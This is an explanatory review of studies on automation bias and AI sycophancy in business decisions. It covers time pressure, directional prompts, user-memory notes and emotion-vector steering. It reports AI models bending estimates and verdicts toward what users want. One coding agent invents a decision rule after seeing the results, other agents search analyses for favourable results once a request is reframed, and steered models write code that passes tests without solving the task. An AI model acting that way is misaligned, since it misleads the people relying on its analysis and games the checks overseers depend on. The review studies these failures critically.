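A company's managers could therefore miss different errors depending on whose project the forecast concerns. A director has reason to question a gloomy forecast about her own product line. A colleague in finance with no connection to the product line may take the same forecast as a sign that the tool is rigorous, and accept it even if it is too pessimistic. If so, asking an uninvolved person to review the director's decision would reduce one kind of bias but could add another. Nobody has tested this with managers, and forecasts, unlike marks, have no checklist that gives the right answer.

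### Time pressure

Some earlier studies found that people relied on automated advice more when time was short, and others found that they relied on it less. People in a hurry might be expected to accept more errors because they have less time to check the advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with help from a working AI system. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

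The AI reduced participants' mean error from 13.55 percentage points to 11.74 without time pressure, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common genetic test. They counted cases in which an expert working alone had been on the correct side of the threshold but followed the AI's advice to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%. In another 29 judgements, the AI's advice led an expert to correct a mistake.

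The tool therefore improved the average estimate, even though it moved slightly more estimates to the wrong side of the 25% threshold than to the correct side. This is possible because most improvements did not cross the threshold. For example, an expert who moves from 60% to 50% when the true figure is 45% makes a better estimate, but both estimates are above 25%.

Some of the 38 errors might have happened without AI. Experts often disagree about the share of tumour cells, and the same expert could give a different answer two weeks later. No group did the second round without AI, so the experiment can't show how often that would have happened. But the 7% is a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher when the AI was wrong.

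#### Frequency and size of the errors

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. It occurred in 19 of 280 judgements with a time limit and 19 of 280 without one. When it did occur, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.79 percentage points with a time limit and 19.42 without one. Errors varied widely within both groups of 19, so chance could easily have produced this difference.

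There is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of weight on advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

Higher reliance need not be a bias, because the experts' own estimates were also worse when they were rushed. The deserved weight on advice, r/(1 + r), depends on how the variance of a person's errors compares with the adviser's. Suppose the AI was as accurate as an expert with no time limit, so that r was 1 and the deserved weight was 0.50. Experts' mean error when working alone rose from 13.55 to 15.29 under time pressure. If the variance of their errors rose with the square of the mean error, r became:

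(15.29 / 13.55)² = 1.27

The deserved weight would then be 1.27/2.27 = 0.56, a rise of 0.06, which is the same as the increase in the experts' reliance. The calculation assumes that the AI's errors were independent of the experts', and the AI may not have been that accurate. But it shows that people who rely on a tool more when they are in a hurry may be responding sensibly to their own limitations.

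The pathologists' AI received the same image however rushed they were, but a manager often has to give a tool the information it needs. If she has ten minutes before a meeting, she may forget to mention that a large customer has just left. Time pressure would then make the tool's advice worse when she relies on it most.

The pressure in the experiment was also artificial because it came from a ten-second countdown. In a hospital, pressure usually comes from a long queue of cases, which most managers would find more familiar. Twenty short tasks also can't show what happens at the end of a day of reviewing forecasts.

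#### Experience and confidence

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues grouped them into four bands by experience, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. The difference between the lowest and highest bands was therefore about 0.18, three times the effect of the time limit. Only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band, so this estimate is imprecise.

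Experts who felt sure of their answers when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt sure of the answers they gave with its help relied on it more. A manager's confidence in a decision she made with AI could therefore be a sign that she followed the tool, so it gives her company little reason to skip checking the decision.

### Bonuses and responsibility

Beck and colleagues found no clear effect of a bonus for accuracy, which should encourage people to check. They offered half of the crowdworkers an extra £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%. Those offered the bonus corrected slightly more figures but were no more accurate than the others.

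The bonus offer was a weak test of incentives because an average participant had only a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, an expected value of 7.5 pence, on top of a £1.95 payment. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been trying their best. A bonus can't help someone who doesn't know the rules for counting emissions, and much larger incentives did not prevent the BCG consultants' mistakes.

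Responsibility might matter more than money. In Skitka's flight simulation, people who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors. In the experiment with Greek teachers, perceived responsibility partly explained their deference to harsh AI scores. Both findings are correlations, and neither experiment varied who would have to answer for a mistake.

Being held responsible for outcomes could make managers rely on a tool either less or more. A manager who must explain any bad outcome to the board has a reason to check the tool's analysis. But if the board is much more likely to question her for ignoring the tool than for following it, agreeing with it is safer for her career even when she suspects it is wrong. The bail judges who became more lenient when an algorithm recommended leniency may have done so because the recommendation offered similar protection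 from blame.

### The conditions compared

The table rates how well the evidence supports each effect in the setting where researchers studied it. Applying these results to managers adds uncertainty, except for the last row, which comes from the experiment with performance ratings.

| Condition | Effect | Strength of evidence | Tested on managers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialists do familiar work** | Less over-reliance | Moderate: a pattern across studies that also differ in motivation (Ziadeh and Knoche) | No |
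| **People form their own view first** | Less over-reliance | Limited: a few studies (Ziadeh and Knoche) | No |
| **People have more skill and AI knowledge** | Less over-reliance, similar under-reliance | Limited: two groups surveyed three years apart (Kahn and colleagues) | No, cadets |
| **The tool is consistently accurate** | More over-reliance when it does err | Moderate: a review of earlier studies, cited by Kahn and colleagues | Unclear |
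| **Rejecting an answer takes more work** | More missed errors, fewer unnecessary corrections | Strong: a large randomised experiment (Beck and colleagues) | No, crowdworkers |
| **People have favourable attitudes to AI** | More missed errors | Moderate: a correlation, with an AI that was usually wrong (Beck and colleagues) | No, crowdworkers |
| **The AI's error is too harsh** | More deference than to a person's error | Strong: a large randomised experiment (Goulas and colleagues) | No, teachers |
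| **Time is short** | More weight on advice, no more frequent automation bias, possibly larger errors | Limited: 28 people (Rosbach and colleagues) | No, pathology experts |
| **Accuracy earns a small bonus** | No clear effect | Limited: the bonus was tiny (Beck and colleagues) | No, crowdworkers |
| **People see the AI as responsible** | More over-reliance | Limited: correlations (Goulas and colleagues; Skitka) | No, teachers and students |
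| **The advice is unwelcome** | Less use of the advice | Moderate: one randomised experiment with a hypothetical employee (Lin and colleagues) | Yes |

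## Does the analysis change when the user wants a particular answer?

Most of the experiments on over-reliance used advice that researchers had fixed in advance, but a language model's advice depends partly on the director's request. If her hopes change the answer, she can weigh the advice sensibly and still end up believing what she wanted to.

Sycophancy is the usual word for this, but *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term has no consistent definition. Researchers have applied it to agreeing with a user's false claim, to excessive praise and to withholding criticism. A model described as "less sycophantic" might therefore give more reliable figures, or just fewer compliments. The director needs to know whether her request changes the 20% estimate, the verdict drawn from it, or only the tone.

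### How training on human approval produces sycophancy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train language models on human ratings. The model writes answers, people rate them or pick the better of two, and further training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answers people preferred.

A rater who compares two answers about the director's product line usually can't check the forecast, so she judges what she can see. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer "the line has a realistic path back to profit" to "the line will probably not recover". The hopeful answer then gets the higher average score. Training favours the higher-scoring answer rather than reproducing the raters' 55–45 split, so the model may end up giving the hopeful answer far more than 55% of the time.

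Research partly supports this account. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who traced some of the sycophancy they found to human preference data that rewarded agreement over correctness. According to Allen and Peterson, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in models from several developers and suggested that the training text also contributes, because it contains many conversations in which agreeing is normal.

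### People trust flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models side with their users. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Voters there had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

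The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those whose AI took their side were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

However, the AI in the comparison group was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 25% gap is therefore between a flattering AI and a critical one, and it would probably have been smaller if the comparison AI had been balanced.

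Participants rated the flattering AI's answers 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that this gives developers little reason to reduce sycophancy. If a company trains its models on users' satisfaction, the training also reinforces the flattery that users prefer.

People did not seem to notice the flattery. Some described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", or said it gave an "honest assessment". Users of the critical version made such comments about as often, even though each system's instructions had determined its position before the conversation began.

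Believing that an adviser is objective may also make flattery more effective. In another of the experiments, 801 people read advice about an imagined conflict, and the flattering advice had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective. This is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign people's opinions of the adviser. How far the advice swayed participants did not clearly depend on whether they were told it came from an AI or a person, or on whether its style was warm or machine-like.

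If the director believes that software cannot be biased because it has no feelings, she may make the same mistake and treat a flattering analysis of her product line as an independent opinion. But the earlier examples were personal conflicts, where nobody can calculate who was right, and a model has less room to flatter when the answer can be calculated from a spreadsheet.

The rate of sycophancy also seems to vary widely by subject. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its definition of sycophancy also included whether praise was proportionate, so the 9% is not comparable with the figures in *Science*. Neither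 source gives a rate for business analysis.

### The estimate

Researchers need data with a known right answer to test whether a user's wishes change a calculation. Allen and Peterson simulated five years of monthly prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. By the end of the period, the merger had raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. The average increase across all six departments was 4.17%.

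Finding this figure takes skill, because the price rises were gradual and the hospitals joined the merged group at different times. A competent analysis that averages over all the months after the merger includes many months when prices had barely risen. Two standard methods of this kind give 1.8% and 2.2%. An answer of about 2% is therefore respectable, although it understates the eventual effect.

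All 14 models received the same data with each of three requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The positive one began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and the negative one began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". Allen and Peterson ran each request 30 times per model, or 15 times for Google's models, which cost far more to run. They then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

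The more accurate models tended to give higher estimates after the positive request and lower ones after the negative request. Estimates fell especially sharply for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the most advanced models tested.

Allen and Peterson measure the fall with a compliance ratio:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate after the negative request) / neutral estimate

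If a model's average estimate is 2.0% after the neutral request and 0.5% after the negative one, the ratio is (2.0 − 0.5)/2.0 = 0.75, meaning the negative request removed three-quarters of the effect. A ratio of 0 means the request changed nothing, and 1 means the effect disappeared. Allen and Peterson calculate the ratio for each department and average the six results. They add a millionth to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

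#### Do more accurate models bend more easily?

Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and stability trade off, since the models that did best after the neutral request often had the highest compliance ratios. This would be a problem for a company that chooses its tools by benchmark scores. But their measure of stability may have created part of the pattern.

The ratio exaggerates small differences in the three departments where the true effect was zero. Suppose a model estimates a 0.1% rise in oncology prices after the neutral request and a 0.1% fall after the negative one. Both estimates are practically zero, but the ratio is (0.1 + 0.1)/0.1 = 2. In cardiology, an estimate that dropped from 8% to 2% would seriously mislead the reader, yet the ratio would be only 0.75.

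The ratio can even have the wrong sign. If the neutral estimate for oncology is −0.1% and the negative request moves it to −0.2%, the ratio is −1. That counts as resisting the request, although the estimate moved in the direction the user wanted. One extreme value can outweigh the other five departments in the average. This problem affects accurate models most, because they correctly put the three unaffected departments close to zero.

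A poor model can also look stable. If it finds no effect whatever the request, its compliance ratio is 0, the score for perfect stability. A better model that finds the price rise after the neutral request can score worse, because its estimate can fall when the request changes.

The estimates may also have fallen less than the ratio suggests. Allen and Peterson counted a response that concluded "no effect" as an estimate of zero. Suppose the calculated rise is 2.0% in all 20 responses to the negative request, but 15 of them conclude that there was no effect because the rise is too uncertain to matter. The recorded average is then 5 × 2.0% / 20 = 0.5%, which gives a ratio of 0.75 even though every calculation produced the same result. Part of the apparent change in the estimates could therefore be a change in the responses' conclusions.

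The requests did affect more than the wording, though. Models generally used fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between hospitals, most often after the neutral request. Very few responses allowed for the gradual build-up of the price rises, and those that did came disproportionately from advanced models after the positive request. In these cases, the slanted request may have improved the analysis, since allowing for the build-up moves the estimate towards the true 4.17%, but the user could not have known that.

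There is therefore fairly good evidence that directional prompts can change an analysis, but only weak evidence for a trade-off. Relabelling hospitals as shops shows that the result doesn't depend on the medical setting, but both versions used numbers with the same structure. The comparison also uses 14 models from only four companies, and models from the same company are probably similar.

#### Stable estimates in another experiment

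Asher and colleagues (2026) found much more stable results. They had two coding agents (AI systems that write and run analysis code with little supervision) analyse data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda report that the agents' estimates held steady under ordinary pressure, including an open request for significant results, which the agents refused as scientific misconduct.

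The agents stopped refusing when the request was framed differently, and they searched through many versions of the analysis for a stronger result. An agent that refuses an obviously improper request may therefore still comply with an improper one that sounds respectable. The search inflated results more where the original study's design left the analyst more choices.

The two experiments may have produced different results because they asked for opposite findings. Asher and colleagues asked for an effect where the published studies had found almost none, which is a well-known form of research misconduct. In their negative request, Allen and Peterson asked models to find nothing where an effect existed, which models may not associate with misconduct. The experiments also used different data, software and scoring rules, so this explanation is only a guess.

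If it is right, it matters for business, because managers often want to hear that nothing is wrong. A director who asks a tool to show that a price increase didn't drive customers away is asking for a null result, and her request doesn't sound like cheating.

#### Hints and instructions

Defenders of the models could reply that "I want to show" is an instruction, and that a good assistant follows instructions. Allen and Peterson answer that a helpful model could present its findings charitably, or suggest other analyses, without changing the estimate. They compare a model that changes the estimate to a calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 because the user said she needed a 5.

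The comparison is fair for estimates. If the director writes, "Show me how this product can recover," the tool can properly answer by listing what would have to go right, such as a new distributor or a 10% cut in costs, without changing the 20% figure. The answer becomes misleading if the tool raises that figure to 60% or leaves it out.

### The verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured estimates and verdicts separately. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already answered this question in different ways. Each agent did the whole task 20 times for each version of the request, from writing a plan and choosing methods to running the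 analysis and writing a conclusion.

After a neutral request, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20. Human teams reached that conclusion at a similar rate (8 of 72).

#### Telling the agent what to believe

In a second version, the request first told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed many of their methods, but their average estimates stayed almost the same. Claude Code concluded that the claim was supported in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3, differences that chance could easily produce.

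The human researchers' estimates, by contrast, did lean toward their opinions. Teams opposed to immigration reported an average effect of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for teams with neutral views. Both effects are tiny, and the teams' opinions were not randomly assigned. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that machine analysis is less partisan than human analysis. The human teams' verdicts did not show the same pattern. Two of the 24 teams in each group declared support.

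#### Telling the agent what to find

The third version instructed the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5.

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. The average share of estimates in a run that supported the hypothesis at the usual level of statistical significance rose from 18.7% to 26.0%. With only 20 runs of each kind, this increase could be due to chance or to a modest real shift. Roughly three-quarters of the estimates still did not support the hypothesis, although 90% of the conclusions did.

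In the director's company, the equivalent would be a report with 20 forecasts for her product line. After a neutral request, five forecasts show the line recovering, and the report concludes that recovery is unlikely. After a request for the most encouraging defensible analysis, six might show a recovery, and the summary might conclude that the evidence supports continued investment. A colleague who checked the arithmetic would find no mistake. Repeating the request would not help much either, since Claude Code's runs agreed with each other 18 times out of 20.

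Codex's analysis may also have changed more than its verdicts did. The share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction was not steering Codex's methods, but an analyst who wanted to please the user would also leave out contrary results. The drop could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

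#### Why written rules did not protect the verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what result would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and statistically significant. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of 20 plans after the neutral request, but in only eight after the instruction to favour the hypothesis. At least 10 of the other 12 runs with that instruction ended in support.

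That can't be the whole explanation. Of the 20 runs, 18 ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also ended in support. After the neutral request, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Rules alone evidently gave little protection once the agent was told to favour one side.

The reason may be that the agent both wrote the rules and decided whether to apply them. Demanding rules that required a certain number of significant results fell from six runs to two, and conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. In one run, the agent saw the results and then announced a new rule that counted 16 of 18 estimates pointing the right way as support. A rule that the director's company writes before the analysis would be harder to drop.

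People can also draw conclusions that don't match their results. In the original study of the 73 human teams, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. No experiment has given human analysts the instruction that Claude Code received, so nobody knows whether they would have followed it less often. Some would surely have objected, but an employee whose bonus depends on the director might not.

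The instruction was also far more explicit than most business requests. Few managers write "select the results that fit my hypothesis", though "make the best case for keeping the line" comes close. The experiment is good evidence that a user can get a slanted verdict by asking for it, but not that the verdict will be slanted whenever she reveals which answer she wants. It tested only two agents on one research question, and they reacted very differently.

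### Tone, and requests for harsh criticism

Balani and Panda tested tone and substance together. They gave a model a written summary of statistical results and asked it to explain them. The model had no calculations to change. Some requests were neutral, and some asked for complete honesty. Others told the model to be as brutally critical as possible, or to search for any sign of a meaningful result and argue for it persuasively.

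They combined these four requests with four invented sets of results. One contained a real effect. Another was confounded, because the length of the responses being studied explained the apparent effect. A third came from a study large enough to show that there was no effect, and the last from a study too small to show whether there was one. They ran each combination 30 times, which produced 480 responses. Another AI model then compared each response with the correct interpretation and marked whether its conclusion was wrong and whether its tone had shifted.

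Responses to the neutral request had almost no problems, and one of the 120 reached a wrong conclusion. The table gives the results for the two slanted requests.

| Results in the summary | Harsh request: wrong conclusion | Harsh request: tone shifted | Positive request: wrong conclusion | Positive request: tone shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real effect** | 97% | 100% | 3% | 47% |
| **Confounded** | 0% | 83% | 0% | 13% |
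| **No effect, large study** | 7% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| **Study too small to tell** | 70% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Balani and Panda write in their summary that wrong conclusions were concentrated in two combinations, but the table shows a third, at 70%. They also write that confounded results almost entirely prevented shifts in both conclusions and tone. This holds for conclusions, but the harsh request still changed the tone in 83% of responses to confounded results.

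#### Flattery was rare

Only 5 of the 480 responses described the results more positively than they deserved. Even when instructed to be highly persuasive about the positive side, the model almost never presented a weak result as a good one.

The 100% figure for the small study therefore doesn't show flattery. The correct interpretation was that the study was inconclusive. Although the user had asked for encouragement, most of the responses declined to claim a positive result and noted the small sample. But they then wrongly treated the study as good evidence of no effect.

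#### Harshness was not the same as honesty

The harsh request did far more damage. In 29 of 30 responses, the model cast doubt on an effect that was real and well supported. It treated features such as the sample size, or how similar the effects were across tasks, as reasons for suspicion, though it didn't invent any figures.

Managers who worry about flattery may ask an AI tool to criticize a forecast harshly. Suppose a director does this because she wants the truth, but her product line really is recovering. The tool may give her a list of plausible objections, and she may close a line she should have kept. Her wording would have influenced the harsh answer as much as it would a flattering one, but she would probably trust the harsh one more. The Greek teachers who took an AI's harsh marks as a sign of competence made a similar mistake.

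Asking for honesty worked much better. The request was to avoid softening or exaggerating anything and to separate what the data supported from what was uncertain. With this request, the model drew no wrong conclusions from three of the four sets of results, and 13% of its conclusions were wrong for the study that was too small. The request also reduced hedging. Responses about the real effect contained an average of 3.1 hedging words after the honest request, 4.6 after the neutral one and 9.6 after the harsh one.

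#### How far to trust these figures

An AI judge produced all of these percentages, and the paper reports no comparison with human judges. Allen and Peterson also used a model to classify responses, but they had a research assistant code 46 of them independently and found close agreement.

Balani and Panda's judge seems to have mislabeled tone. A "tone-only" shift was supposed to mean that the conclusion was still correct. But when the effect was real and the request was harsh, the judge marked 97% of responses as having the wrong conclusion and 100% as having a tone-only shift, so nearly all of them carried contradictory labels. The label also doesn't record whether the tone became warmer or colder. Because positive glosses were so rare, many of the shifts after the positive request may not have been flattering.

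A careful analyst who saw only the summary might also have raised some of the doubts that were marked "wrong", because the judge knew the results were genuine and the analyst would not. The results were synthetic, and the paper doesn't name the model that wrote the responses, so the percentages may not hold for other models or for real company data. Still, the judge's errors can't easily explain the gap between 0% after the neutral request and 97% after the harsh one.

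### What the tool knows about the user

The director's hopes can reach the model even if the request doesn't mention them, because many business tools store notes about their users and add those notes to the model's input. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested how such notes affect financial analysis. They work for Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses.

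The researchers tested eight models on two sets of questions about companies' finances. In FinanceBench, the model receives the relevant documents. In Finance Agent, it has to find the information itself with software tools. The researchers then either disputed the model's answer or gave the model a note about the user.

#### Arguing with the answer

Some models stayed accurate when the user disagreed. GPT-5.2 answered 87% of the FinanceBench questions correctly at first, and still scored 87% after the user rejected its answer and proposed a wrong one. But Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 89% to 69%.

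Zhao and colleagues describe the losses from disagreement as low to modest, but on Finance Agent, five of the eight models lost at least 20 percentage points when the user proposed a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 again lost nothing. Some figures are inconsistent between the paper's tables, so small differences between models may not mean much.

This matters because the director is likely to argue with a result she dislikes and less likely to challenge one that pleases her. If she writes, "That can't be right, I think it's nearer 60%," some models will keep the 20% figure and others may drop it. A model that changes its answer when challenged will therefore mostly drop findings she dislikes.

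#### Notes about preferences

Notes about the user's views did more harm in most cases. Adding a note that conflicted with the correct answer lowered GPT-5.2's score on FinanceBench from 87% to 49% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. Harmless notes, such as one about a preference for brief answers, made little difference, so the damage came from the content of the notes rather than the extra text. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66% on Finance Agent with the conflicting notes in its instructions and 65% without them, although the paper claims that no model was robust.

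These results seem to contradict those of Alizadeh and colleagues, whose agents mostly ignored a stated belief, but the notes were much more specific than that belief. The belief about immigration concerned a broad hypothesis, while the notes often disputed the exact answer to the question. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model write the notes, gave it the correct answers, and told it to produce whatever was most likely to mislead, so real notes about users would rarely target the answer as precisely.

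Some of the notes also contained legitimate instructions. One included the method the user's team uses to calculate payables days, which is how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. The team used the amount owed at the end of the year rather than the year's average, and did not adjust for changes in stock.

Suppose a company owes its suppliers $20 million at the start of the year and $30 million at the end. Its cost of sales is $180 million and its stock grows by $20 million. Using the average amount owed and adding the growth in stock to the cost of sales gives 365 × 25 / 200 ≈ 46 days. The team's method uses the year-end amount, the unadjusted cost of sales and a 360-day year, which gives 360 × 30 / 180 = 60 days. Both are defensible. A model that used the team's formula would be doing what a new employee should do, unless the question specified a different one, but its answer would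 still be marked wrong on the benchmark.

Another note came closer to pure pressure. It described a senior analyst who had reported AI assistants for calculating a company's annual growth at more than 18%, and who could approve or reject AI tools for the whole team. The analyst's seniority is no evidence about the company's growth, but the note also claimed that higher figures came from unadjusted revenue, which a good analyst would check before dismissing. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects both sycophancy and reasonable attention to the user's methods, and the paper doesn't show how much each contributed.

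A model could avoid most of the harm by stating which assumption it had adopted and why, but this was uncommon. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the note's influence in only 26% of its FinanceBench answers, and 76% of its wrong answers contained no acknowledgement. When the notes came through a software tool instead, as they might in an office system, its accuracy on FinanceBench fell only to 79%, but on Finance Agent it acknowledged their influence just 2% of the time.

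Zhao and colleagues also had a second model remove biased preferences before the main model saw them. This raised GPT-5.2's FinanceBench score from 49% to 67%, still well below the original 87%. A company using such a filter would want it to keep the team's formula for payables days and delete the analyst's dislike of high growth figures. That is difficult to automate because both are phrased as statements about how the user likes the work done.

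## Do emotional wording and inherited human biases change machine analysis?

A director can influence a model's answer without revealing which answer she wants. She might mention that she hasn't slept for a week, or describe her product line's 20% chance of recovery as an 80% chance of failure. The analysis shouldn't change, because neither statement affects the product line's prospects.

Human advisers often soften bad news for someone who is upset and judge the same risk differently depending on how it is described. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up similar habits. Research on these habits does not settle whether a model feels anything, since a model could soften bad news simply because people do so throughout its training text.

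### Emotional wording in the request

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, put 52 questions to the March 2025 version of GPT-4, each with a neutral, a positive and a negative wording. In one neutral wording, Bardol asked whether coffee improves concentration. Bardol called this obvious in the positive wording and dubious in the negative one, and invited the model to agree in both. GPT-4 then rated each of its answers as positive, neutral or negative.

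| Wording of the question | Positive answer | Neutral answer | Negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 50.0% | 48.1% | 1.9% |
| **Neutral** | 15.4% | 73.1% | 11.5% |
| **Negative** | 34.6% | 53.8% | 11.5% |

Negative wording produced more than twice as many positive answers as neutral wording did, and it did not increase the number of negative answers. Bardol calls this "emotional rebound" and suggests that GPT-4 compensates for a user's negativity. If the same happened in business, a director who worded a request negatively might get a more positive report than one who worded it neutrally.

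The ratings may not support this, because GPT-4 had to judge whether its answer took an "affirmative" position on the question. An affirmative answer to "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" could mean that coffee helps or that the claim is dubious. Some of the apparent rebound may be agreement with the user. Calling a claim dubious also expresses opinion more than emotion, so the experiment overlaps with tests of sycophancy.

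Some of Bardol's figures also conflict. The percentages in the table imply 13 negative answers, but his overall count is 21. On sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, GPT-4 gave negative answers to 67% of the negatively worded questions and to none of the positively worded ones, yet he concludes that tone made almost no difference on those topics. He collected only one answer to each version, and no people answered the same questions for comparison. The experiment is weak evidence that a user's mood changes the substance of an analysis.

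Repeated criticism can change a model's tone. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of distressed wording in models' output, found more of it as users rejected more answers with messages such as "No, that's not right". When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", frustration scores stayed flat, even on unsolvable puzzles. A director who keeps rejecting a forecast might get increasingly agitated replies, but the scores don't show whether the forecasts would get worse.

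### Models trained to sound warm

A developer can also make a model friendlier to everyone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this affects the content of a model's answers as well as the tone, using five models from 2024, including GPT-4o.

The researchers took 3,667 answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them with more empathy and validation, keeping the facts the same. They trained each model on the rewritten answers, then compared it with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

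The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.) When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference to the gap.

The warm models were also more likely to accept a user's mistake. In one example, a user asks for the capital of France and adds, "I think the answer is London." When users stated wrong beliefs like this, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals.

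Further training in any style might have increased the models' errors, so the researchers also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so warmth is the more likely cause. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction often occur together in human writing, so a model that learns one may also learn the other.

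A company could easily miss this problem when choosing a tool. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a test of mathematical reasoning, and only the smallest model did noticeably worse on a test of broad knowledge. A finance team might find nothing wrong with a friendly assistant's arithmetic, then get worse answers when an anxious manager tells the assistant what she believes.

Companies can also make a tool warmer without training, by adding an instruction to its setup. In the experiment, this had smaller and less consistent effects than training did, but it reduced one model's accuracy by up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

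None of the tests involved business analysis. No people took them either, so they can't show whether a warm model loses more accuracy than a warm colleague would. Other training methods might preserve both warmth and accuracy. Still, the experiment gives much better evidence than Bardol's that tone and substance can change together, because the questions had known answers and the researchers compared each model with its earlier version.

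### Emotion-related patterns inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for the source of such behaviour inside one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

Researchers had a language model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. They fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion. Subtracting the average across all emotions from each of these left a pattern typical of that emotion, called an emotion vector.

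These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The researchers gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the model's activations matched the "afraid" vector more closely.

#### Changing the activations

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding the vectors to its activations, or subtracting them, while it answered. At a strength of 0.1, the change was a tenth of the activations' average size.

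In one test, a user claimed to predict the future through painting. Without steering, the model politely explained why this was probably coincidence. When the researchers added the "loving" vector, it encouraged the belief and suggested painting scenes of hope. When they subtracted the vector, it rejected the claim more bluntly than usual. In general, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting any of these vectors made it harsher.

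Steering also affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector subtracted at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time with the vector added at the same strength.

The cheating was not always obvious from the wording. Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, describes some of the steered model's reasoning as "composed and methodical".

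#### What steering means for business use

A manager's message might have an effect similar to adding a vector to the model's activations. For example, a message saying that she will lose her job if the product line closes may make the "desperate" vector more active. In the experiments, a message from an unemployed user facing eviction was associated with that vector. But nobody showed that an ordinary message activates it strongly enough to change a sales forecast.

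The researchers also designed their tests to provoke bad behaviour, with impossible tasks and implausible claims, so the cheating rates cannot be used to estimate how often a business tool would cut corners. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rarely severely sycophantic in these tests. There was no human group for comparison.

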